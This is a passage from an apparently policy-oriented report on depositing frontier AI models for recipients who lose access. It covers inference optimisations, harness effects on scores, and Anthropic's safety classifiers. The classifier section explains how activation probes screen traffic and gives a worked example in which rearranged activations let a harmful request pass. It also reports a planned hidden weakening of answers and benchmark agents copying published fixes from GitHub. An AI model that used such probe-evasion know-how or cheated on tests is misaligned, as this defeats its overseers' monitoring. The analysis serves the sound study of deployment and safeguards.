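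DeepSeek also reported that the service used 226.75 nodes on average and cost $87,072 for the day, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU per hour. That is about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing input. DeepSeek calculated that charging R1's full price for every token would have made a profit of 545% on its costs, but said its real revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night.

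### Which optimisations affect the answers

Expert parallelism, separate prefill machines and speculative decoding in principle change only speed, but expert parallelism also changes the order of additions, with the small effects on scores already described. To remove one source of this drift in V4, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own, DeepGEMM, and wrote attention kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results regardless of a request's position in a batch. *DeepSeek-V4* reports almost no loss of speed from these changes. A recipient who went back to cuBLAS would no longer get bit-for-bit identical results.

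Speculative decoding can also change a model's answers if one detail is wrong. DSpark sets how many of the draft model's guesses to check based on how busy the machines are and how confident the draft model is. Cheng and colleagues show that this number must not depend on the content of guesses the full model has not yet checked, or the output will no longer follow the full model's probabilities. DeepSeek's live system avoids the problem by basing the number on predictions from two steps earlier. An engineer who changed the scheduler to use newer information could bias the answers without seeing an error.

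The prompt cache in V4.1-Flash goes further and deliberately accepts approximate results. Each layer of this model has a local form of attention that covers only the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek stopped keeping that part of the cache on disk because it took up so much space. To rebuild it exactly, the engine would have to go back 128 tokens for each layer, because every layer depends on the one below. For the lower half of the model, which has 20 layers, that means

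20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens.

DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges that the result depends on where the cached text ended, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers on different days. DeepSeek reports that the effect on answers is barely noticeable. It uses a similar shortcut in the upper half of the model for every prompt, and imitated that shortcut during the last stage of training so that the model would adapt to it. A recipient who replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation would be running the model in a way DeepSeek did not train it for.

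The same model stores its main cache in a four-bit format, which it was also trained to use. It includes two lookup tables, called Engram, with 196 billion parameters in addition to the 552 billion in the main network. Public engines can keep these tables in a server's ordinary memory, where someone might mistake them for another cache, but they are learned weights, and the model would give different answers without them.

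### What a plain engine would cost

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of what a recipient would lose by running the same weights without the optimisations. Dividing the day's tokens by the throughput per node gives about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, a total of 226, which agrees with the average DeepSeek reported.

| | Nodes with optimisations | Without the prompt cache | Without the combined expert kernel | Without multi-token guessing | Nodes without optimisations |
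|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 95 | × 2.29 | × 1.50 to 1.73 | No effect | About 325 to 380 |
| Decode | 131 | No effect | × 1.50 to 1.73 | × 1.5 | About 295 to 340 |

Without the cache, the machines would process all 608 billion input tokens, 2.29 times the 266 billion that were new. The factor of 1.5 for guessing comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that DSpark raised total output by about half at a moderate speed per user. On these assumptions the service would need 620 to 720 nodes, around three times as many, and the day would cost roughly $240,000 to $275,000.

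The estimate applies gains that DeepSeek measured on its 2026 models to the traffic of its 2025 service, and it assumes that the gains multiply. It exaggerates the loss a little by treating cached tokens as free. It also understates the loss, because it leaves out the gain from expert parallelism and because DSpark was compared with a system that already guessed one token ahead. The true factor could well be higher than three for a recipient who simply loaded the weights on one node. Even at three times the cost, the day's expense would have been about half the revenue at DeepSeek's list prices.

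Losing the cache would affect agents far more. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. With a cache, the engine processes 100,000 input tokens in total. Without one, it processes 1,000 tokens for the first call, 2,000 for the second and so on up to 100,000, a total of 5.05 million. Most public engines can keep a cache in memory, so a recipient would rarely face the full fifty-fold increase, but it could come close on a busy server that had to discard caches between calls.

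The problem for smaller recipients is excess capacity. One prefill unit and one decode unit together need 22 nodes, or 176 GPUs, which would cost about $3.1 million a year at the rent DeepSeek assumed. The decode unit could generate 266,000 tokens per second, enough for more than 12,000 simultaneous answers at the 20 to 22 tokens per second that DeepSeek's users got. A ministry with 300 users at a time could not use most of that capacity, even with a complete deposit.

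It could still get fast answers from a single node. LMSYS measured 271 output tokens per second from V4-Pro on one H20 node serving a single request. At that speed, a job of 200,000 tokens takes about 12 minutes. With the same assumed rent, a million output tokens would cost around $16, about thirty times the average in DeepSeek's service, though V4-Pro is a newer and larger model. That might be acceptable for a few urgent uses.

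Public engines now include many of these techniques too. The vLLM project reports 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 GPU after adding DeepSeek's communication and matrix libraries, separate prefill machines and load balancing for experts. But someone still has to configure these features correctly. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) gives a vLLM command for V4.1-Flash that has 22 settings, including DSpark with five guesses, three separate options for the model's text formats, and 512 GiB of ordinary memory for the cache. A deposit should contain that command as well as the engine.

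### Kernels for one chip family

Most of this speed comes from kernels that work on one kind of chip. In early 2025 DeepSeek released its attention kernels for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. The H20 can run software written for the H800, but it does only 296 trillion low-precision operations per second, compared with the H800's 1,979 trillion. A recipient with H20 chips would need more of them and would have to use different settings. The kernels would not run on another company's chips.

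Developers may also keep some kernels private. *DeepSeek-V4* reports tests of the combined expert kernel on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, but the version DeepSeek open-sourced is written in CUDA, for NVIDIA. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that software for Ascend and for chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company, came out alongside the weights of an earlier model, V3.2-Exp. A deposit for a recipient that cannot buy NVIDIA chips would have to include software for the chips it can use, and the depositor would have to test the software on them beforehand.

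Anthropic's TPU and Trainium code runs on chips that Google and Amazon keep mostly in their own data centres. A country that had lost access to Claude through US export controls might be unable to rent those chips either, so probably only the NVIDIA GPU version of Anthropic's three implementations would be useful to it.

Moving a model to other chips is possible with enough skill. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, got V4-Flash running on the AMD MI250, an older chip, with its original compressed weights. Huang had to restore correct output as well as speed, and used different kernels for operations of different shapes. The model then generated about 89 tokens per second for one request and 1,327 in total for 64 simultaneous requests, or roughly 21 per request. These speeds are usable, but they come from one engineer's tests on coding requests.

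Huang could start from a published architecture and an engine that already supported it. SemiAnalysis found that both vLLM and SGLang could run V4-Pro on NVIDIA chips as soon as it was publicly released, and that most of the advertised setups worked without major problems. The makers of those engines will never have seen a sealed model's architecture, so the recipient of such a model would have only the kernels in the deposit and whatever the recipient's own engineers could write.

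## System prompts and harnesses: Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra

The August 2025 faults were in the software that ran Claude's weights. When users began to complain about Claude again in March 2026, the trouble was in Claude Code, the harness that writes the model's system prompt and decides how much of the conversation to send back to the model at each step. The weights and the inference engine were working normally.

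Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints about Claude Code to three changes Anthropic made outside the models. The changes also made the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork worse. Customers who called the same models directly through the API noticed no difference, because the API had not changed.

| Change | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March to 7 April |
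| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruction to be brief | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April |

### A lower default

Claude Code sends a reasoning-effort level with every request, much like the one in gpt-oss's system message. Users can change it with a command. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program looked frozen, and the extra tokens used up customers' allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly weaker results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March.

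Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible selector, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The default is now high for most models and "xhigh", a level above that, for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic made a trade-off that its customers disliked; no software malfunctioned. A recipient could make the same trade-off without noticing, because the weights don't record which level users were getting. Anthropic gives no scores for the two levels, but gpt-oss's maths scores showed how large the effect of changing levels can be.

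### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each earlier edit. It also relies on the prompt cache, which expires if the user is away long enough. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, leaving the engine less text to reprocess.

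Because of a programming error, the deletion didn't stop. Every later request in that session made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest.

Suppose a programmer at the port authority asks Claude Code to move the booking records to a new database, and goes to lunch after ten edits. Under the intended design, the first request after lunch would drop the reasoning behind those edits, and new reasoning would then accumulate. With the error, the model at the twentieth step could see all its earlier edits but only its most recent reasoning. It might find a table it had deliberately left unconverted, have no record of that decision, and convert it. Users described such behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

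OpenAI requires harnesses for gpt-oss to pass the model's reasoning back to it while it is still calling tools, which guards against the same problem. Claude Code already followed such a rule and broke it only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

The error also caused cache misses, because deleting a block from the middle of a conversation forces the engine to reprocess everything after it. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

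### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. After several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, the instruction was released with the model on 16 April.

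While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations after each removal. In one evaluation, the brevity line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

The evidence for the size of this effect is thin. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how much its score varies by chance, and the other evaluations apparently showed a smaller effect. Anthropic also says that the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the same words might be harmless elsewhere. The line may have hurt performance because the model uses the text between tool calls as working notes, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for them.

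### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March and removed the last cause on 20 April. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual mix of good and bad feedback. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems.

The caching error was especially hard to find. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and a period of use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests cover. Many employees also used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments further obscured the error, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic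 later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. A recipient can do both.

These events show that reference outputs recorded at the API can miss problems in Claude Code. A rebuilt copy could have matched Claude's API perfectly on any day that spring while people using Claude Code got worse answers. To catch these problems, the depositor would have had to record whole Claude Code sessions, including some with a long break in the middle.

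The date of the copy matters too. An escrow copy of Claude Code made on a random day between 4 March and 20 April would have had a 41-in-47 chance of containing at least one of the three changes. Only a copy from 10 to 16 April would have contained none of them. Anthropic could ship a better version the following week, but a recipient would have to keep using the copy it had or find the fault itself.

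### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. Humans can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on a set of games that the public has not seen:

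| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points (max) to 80 (low). Effort level made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter, where the model with reasoning effort set to none still beat the best Standard result by 34 points. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. Chance may also help explain why "none" beat "low" by nearly 18 points in the Standard harness, though that is a large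 gap for chance alone to explain.

The harnesses differ in the information they preserve. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the benchmark's official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

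Suppose each picture of the game takes 4,000 characters. The limit then leaves room for 43 pictures, so by the sixtieth action the first 17 are gone. Those probably showed the player trying each control to see what it did. With compaction, a good summary would have kept a line such as "the left button shortens the blue bar".

With reasoning retained and compaction on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

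ARC Prize treats only the Standard score as comparable across models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It now publishes both scores and labels the harness for each. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports after Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

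### Whether a harness is part of the capability

A good argument for the Standard score is that it makes models comparable. If two models run in the same simple harness, the difference between their scores comes from the models. Once each company uses its own harness, nobody can separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down, so a harness that manages the model's memory removes part of the test.

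A strong enough harness may also lift many models to the top of the scale, where the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness software, compared with 30.16% on the official board. If this vendor's claim about its own product holds up, Astra's 99.9% is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it first appears.

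The opposing argument is that the Standard harness takes away something the model was built to use, so its score describes a setup that few customers would choose. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keeps that reasoning in the conversation and summarises when the conversation grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work the same way. The human players who set the baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a moment before.

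OpenAI's settings were not written for these games either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any API customer can use, if the tester reports them along with the cost. He concedes that this makes the comparison between companies less equal.

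The two sides are mostly answering different questions, as ARC Prize says. The Standard score is more useful to a buyer deciding which company trains the better model. But a state that has lost access to Astra cares about what its people could do with the service before the cutoff, including with its memory features, so deployed capability should be measured by the Provider Adapter score. A depositor that wanted to hand over less could cite the Standard score as the official one and argue that a copy scoring 62.7% was complete. The agreement should therefore name the harness as well as the score.

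ARC Prize publishes the code for the Provider Adapter, but that code would not be enough because it switches on features that run on OpenAI's servers. With Sol, for example, the harness sent the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's API supplied the stored reasoning.

A recipient with the weights could easily rebuild part of this. It would run the model itself, so it could read the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers, and its harness could leave that reasoning in the conversation. Compaction is harder to copy. The recipient would need to know when to summarize the conversation, what instructions to use and what format the summary should take. OpenAI says its models train with these features, so a summary in an unfamiliar format might hurt performance, much as a wrong chat template does.

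### Other tests with the model held fixed

Forgetting hurts performance more on ARC-AGI-3 than on most work, so a 36-point gap there may not carry over to other tasks. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the harness's effect on more ordinary work, and their results conflict.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the strongest case that the harness has a large effect on scores. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, with two runs each. The simplest harness did not shorten long conversations or retry failed tool calls. The fullest checked its own work at each step, watched for loops and could go back to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models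 within any one harness were 2.5 to 5 points apart.

Both halves of that comparison favour Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. They picked the three models because these were close together on a leaderboard, and they deliberately made the simplest harness poor. They also count six cases in which two models changed places when the harness changed, but three of these depend on a margin of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. They don't claim that their ratio is universal.

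Score gaps between harnesses can be larger on specialist work. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness made by Latch. Most of the gain came on tasks with many steps.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ask whether switching harnesses changes results more than rerunning the same harness does. They ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use: Claude Code, its open-source rival OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged.

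On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. No harness led consistently. On the other 445 tasks that Liu and Han could score, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model.

The exceptions are more informative than the averages. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, likely because of the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. As a result, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain just short of the usual threshold for statistical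 significance. With one of DeepSeek's models, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 642 programming tasks with three open-weight models and three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. For two of the models, the best and worst harness were less than 2 points apart. The third model scored up to 7.5 points lower in one harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested eight models and four harnesses across several benchmarks and found that the range between models was about five times the range between harnesses.

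The studies are fairly consistent once one accounts for what each compared. Finished, widely used harnesses give similar results on programming tasks. Large gaps appear when one harness lacks something basic, such as memory or a way to continue a response, or when the work is specialised. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 pairings of model and harness, links much of the variation to how a harness reports failures, resumes interrupted work and decides that a task is finished. Each pairing ran only once per task, and settings differed between pairings, so these results only suggest possible causes.

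How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one about using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

A harness also affects cost, and the studies are consistent on this. For one model in Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. Over 100 steps, that text adds 1.66 million input tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. The lightest harness is not always the cheapest. With another model, mini-SWE-agent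 needed 141 steps where Claude Code needed 104, and it used the most tokens of the three. If a harness needs three times as much computing per task, a recipient with a fixed number of GPUs would finish about a third as many tasks in a day.

### Models trained in one harness

Some models depend more on a particular harness because they were trained to work in it. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model developed together with its harness. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar software tasks, one version solved 35.0% in its own harness and 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent. It ended 155 tasks without submitting a solution in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 64 in its own harness. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which fine-tuned models scored up to 29 points lower in a different harness, while the scores of the models they were tuned from varied far less.

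One explanation, from *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026), is that a model learns during training which actions work best with the tools it has. A model trained in a harness with a reliable search tool and a clumsy command line will keep preferring the search tool in a harness where the command line works better. Mu found such preferences in models trained on simple web tasks.

This worries an escrow recipient more than a commercial buyer, because big developers train their models for their own products. But the evidence from frontier models is fairly reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a simple harness with no task-specific tuning matched or beat the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of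 66 cases.

The builders of that simple harness did adapt it to each family of models, because no single set of tools suited them all. They could study models that were already on sale, but the recipient of a sealed model could not study it in the same way. The deposit should therefore describe the tools the model trained with, even if the recipient means to write its own harness.

### Files, environments and live services

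A harness depends on three kinds of thing, and they differ in how far a depositor can hand them over.

| Kind | Examples | How the recipient gets it | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | System prompts, tool definitions, effort levels, response limits, rules for compaction, the harness program | Copies them | A setting changes, or suits a different model |
| Environments | Sandboxes, browsers, compilers, packages | Rebuilds them from stored images | An installer tries to download a missing part |
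| Live services | Search indexes, code hosts, commercial data | Subscribes, or finds a substitute | The provider refuses access, or the content changes |

The files are easy to copy, provided that the depositor picks the right ones. They include the parser that reads the model's tool calls, as Kimi K2's failures on vLLM showed. But the files change often. Anthropic fixed the caching error in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code and removed the brevity line in 2.1.116, on 20 April. Less than six months later, Liu and Han tested Opus 5.5 in version 2.1.280. Each model also needs its own settings, since Anthropic tunes Claude Code before every release. A deposit should therefore pair each set of weights with the harness version that the developer tested with it.

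The newest version of a harness is not necessarily the best. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one harness, tested with the same model, produced no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. A recipient that keeps a working old version may therefore lose little.

Environments are harder, because they contain parts that people rarely think of as part of the product. Two of the three harnesses that Dan and colleagues compared would not install on some of the older system images in their benchmark, because some images lacked a recent version of a standard library and others relied on a package source its maintainers had retired. In 13 attempts, the harness and the grading software used different versions of the same program, and the grader crashed on work that the agent had rebuilt. Liu and Han found that OpenCode downloads a search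 program the first time it needs one, so it fails on a machine with no internet connection.

An ordinary test would miss the harness's reliance on anything it fetches from outside the deposit, because the test machine usually has an internet connection. The depositor should install and run the whole deposit on a machine that has never held the software, with the network switched off. Anything missing will then cause an error while the depositor can still supply it.

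A depositor cannot hand over another company's search index or the current contents of the web, and a model may depend on them more than its users realise. When Liu and Han gave agents internet access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the finished repair from GitHub, the main public host for software projects, in 71% of attempts. Dan and colleagues saw a frontier model copy published solutions on 351 tasks that it had passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them, nearly a third fewer.

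Both teams cut off the network because looking up an existing fix is cheating in a benchmark, though it is ordinary good practice for a programmer in a ministry. The figures exaggerate what that programmer would lose without web access, since every benchmark task has a published solution and most real work doesn't. But a score that the developer recorded with web access includes whatever the web contributed.

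Astra's stored reasoning and compaction reach customers through an API, as a search engine does, but they don't belong to this last group because they are OpenAI's own software, which it could deposit. A developer could also deposit its own sandbox service, but not a news archive that it licenses from a publisher. The parties would have to decide in the agreement whether the deposit should include substitutes for services like the archive. ARC Prize applies a similar test to outside competitors. It counts an entry as open source only if everything needed to run it is public, so downloadable weights alone do not qualify.

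The depositor can measure how much the outside services contribute by recording its reference sessions twice, once with the services connected and once without. The second set is a target the recipient can reach with the deposit alone. The difference between the two sets shows what the recipient would have to buy or build.

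## Safety classifiers: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They have the same underlying weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners.

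The first partners came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, and they get the model with the cyber safeguards off. In its launch post, Anthropic also announced a programme that would give biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. One set of weights can therefore serve at least three groups with different permissions.

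Outsiders can easily miss that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a policy commentary, describes Fable as the "smaller sibling" of Mythos, although the two are the same size. A developer that promised to deposit "the weights of Fable 5" would be handing over Mythos 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ a great deal in the areas the safeguards cover. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, scored 78% of the available points, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model, scored 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. Anthropic passes flagged work to Opus 4.8 in most of its products, so it infers from the flag rate that Fable 5 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks. The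 system card gives no cyber scores for Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform about equally on other work.

### The layers of protection

Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This protection is in the weights, although the CISPA study found that a model's resistance to attack can vary with the inference engine. The other protections are separate from the weights. Anthropic changed the system prompt on its website to correct weaknesses in how the model handled conversations about self-harm. It also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, and runs safety classifiers that screen conversations as they happen and can block answers.

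Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model), and the development of frontier language models. Anthropic also runs a narrower set, aimed at chemical and biological weapons, on all its recent frontier models.

The safeguard against frontier development was originally designed to make Fable 5 less helpful without telling users, rather than to block their requests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the original system card, which said Anthropic would do this by altering the prompt, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal numbers, or attaching a small set of extra learned weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. By 11 June it had replaced these hidden measures with a visible switch to an Opus model. Had it kept them, reference outputs on those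 topics would have come from a deliberately weakened copy, and a recipient could not have told this from the text.

### From request to blocked answer

Fable 5's cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe, which is a very small classifier, screens all traffic using the main model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to the final scores. The system sends flagged conversations to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this purpose, and combines both results to decide whether to block.

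Anthropic based this on its earlier research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes classifiers that score an answer together with the whole conversation, because text that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to what came before. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to allow and block, which Anthropic uses to produce training examples for the classifier.

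The two stages limit the added computation because the more compute-intensive classifier runs only on the few conversations the probe flags. Anthropic puts the research system's added computation at about 1%. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that a method reusing the model's internals detected harmful content slightly better than a standalone classifier that added about 25% to computation, though it cautioned that nobody had yet attacked the internals-based method directly.

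Some of the screening must happen after Fable 5 starts processing a prompt, because a probe needs the main model's activations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, is therefore incomplete when it says that the classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. The safeguards can also intervene late in a job. On ExploitBench they flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average, so a long job may begin on Fable 5 and end on another model.

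The response then depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the newest Opus model answers and the user gets a notice. The API returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has turned on the fallback, which lets another model answer instead. The "live service" that a deposit should match can therefore respond to the same question in at least two ways.

### What a threshold trades

A classifier's output is a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the system acts. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them misuse, and the score is an accurate estimate of the probability of misuse. These figures are invented:

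| Threshold | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 2 | 505 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 stops eight more cases of misuse and blocks 400 more harmless requests, or 50 for each case. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed case costs C_m and a wrongly blocked request costs C_b, the operator should block a request with probability of misuse *p* when

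p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_b, which means p > C_b / (C_b + C_m).

Two parties can agree on how accurate a classifier is and still want different thresholds. An operator who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block should set the threshold at 0.01, while one who thinks it is nine times as bad should set it at 0.1.

Anthropic considers missed misuse very serious, so it makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. Vals AI, which benchmarks models, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The port authority's security team would see blocks constantly, while its booking office might never see one.

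The right threshold also depends on who uses the model. Suppose a recipient gives access only to vetted staff, and one of their 100,000 requests is misuse. At a threshold of 0.01, the classifier would still block about 500 harmless requests, and would catch at most one case of misuse.

### Why a probe fits one set of weights

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight of its own and adds up the results:

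s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the *h* values are the activations for one token, and the *w* values and *b* are what the probe learned. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns *s* into a number between 0 and 1. According to an explainer from the United Nations University, Anthropic's probes look at 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the probe has weights of 1.5 and −1 and a *b* of −1, and a harmful request produces activations of 2 and 0.5. Then *s* is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Now suppose a second model is identical except that its two activations have swapped places, with every matrix rearranged to match. It gives the same answers to every prompt, but the probe now receives 0.5 and 2 for the same request, so *s* is −2.25, the score is 0.10, and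 the request passes.

What each internal number represents is largely an accident of training, so it differs greatly between separately trained models. Anthropic therefore can't move Fable 5's probe to Opus 4.8, and a recipient can't use it to protect an open-weight model. The second-stage classifier is more portable because it works on text, but it needs its own weights, tokenizer and template, as well as chips to run on.

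A probe also depends on the serving engine. Serving engines normally return only text and token probabilities, so the deposited one would need extra code to pass activations from the right layer to the probe. A recipient who switched to a standard public engine could lose the first stage of screening while the model's answers to ordinary questions stayed the same.

### The suspension of June 2026

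According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on 2 June. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order from the US Department of Commerce. The letter's text is not public, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed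 available.

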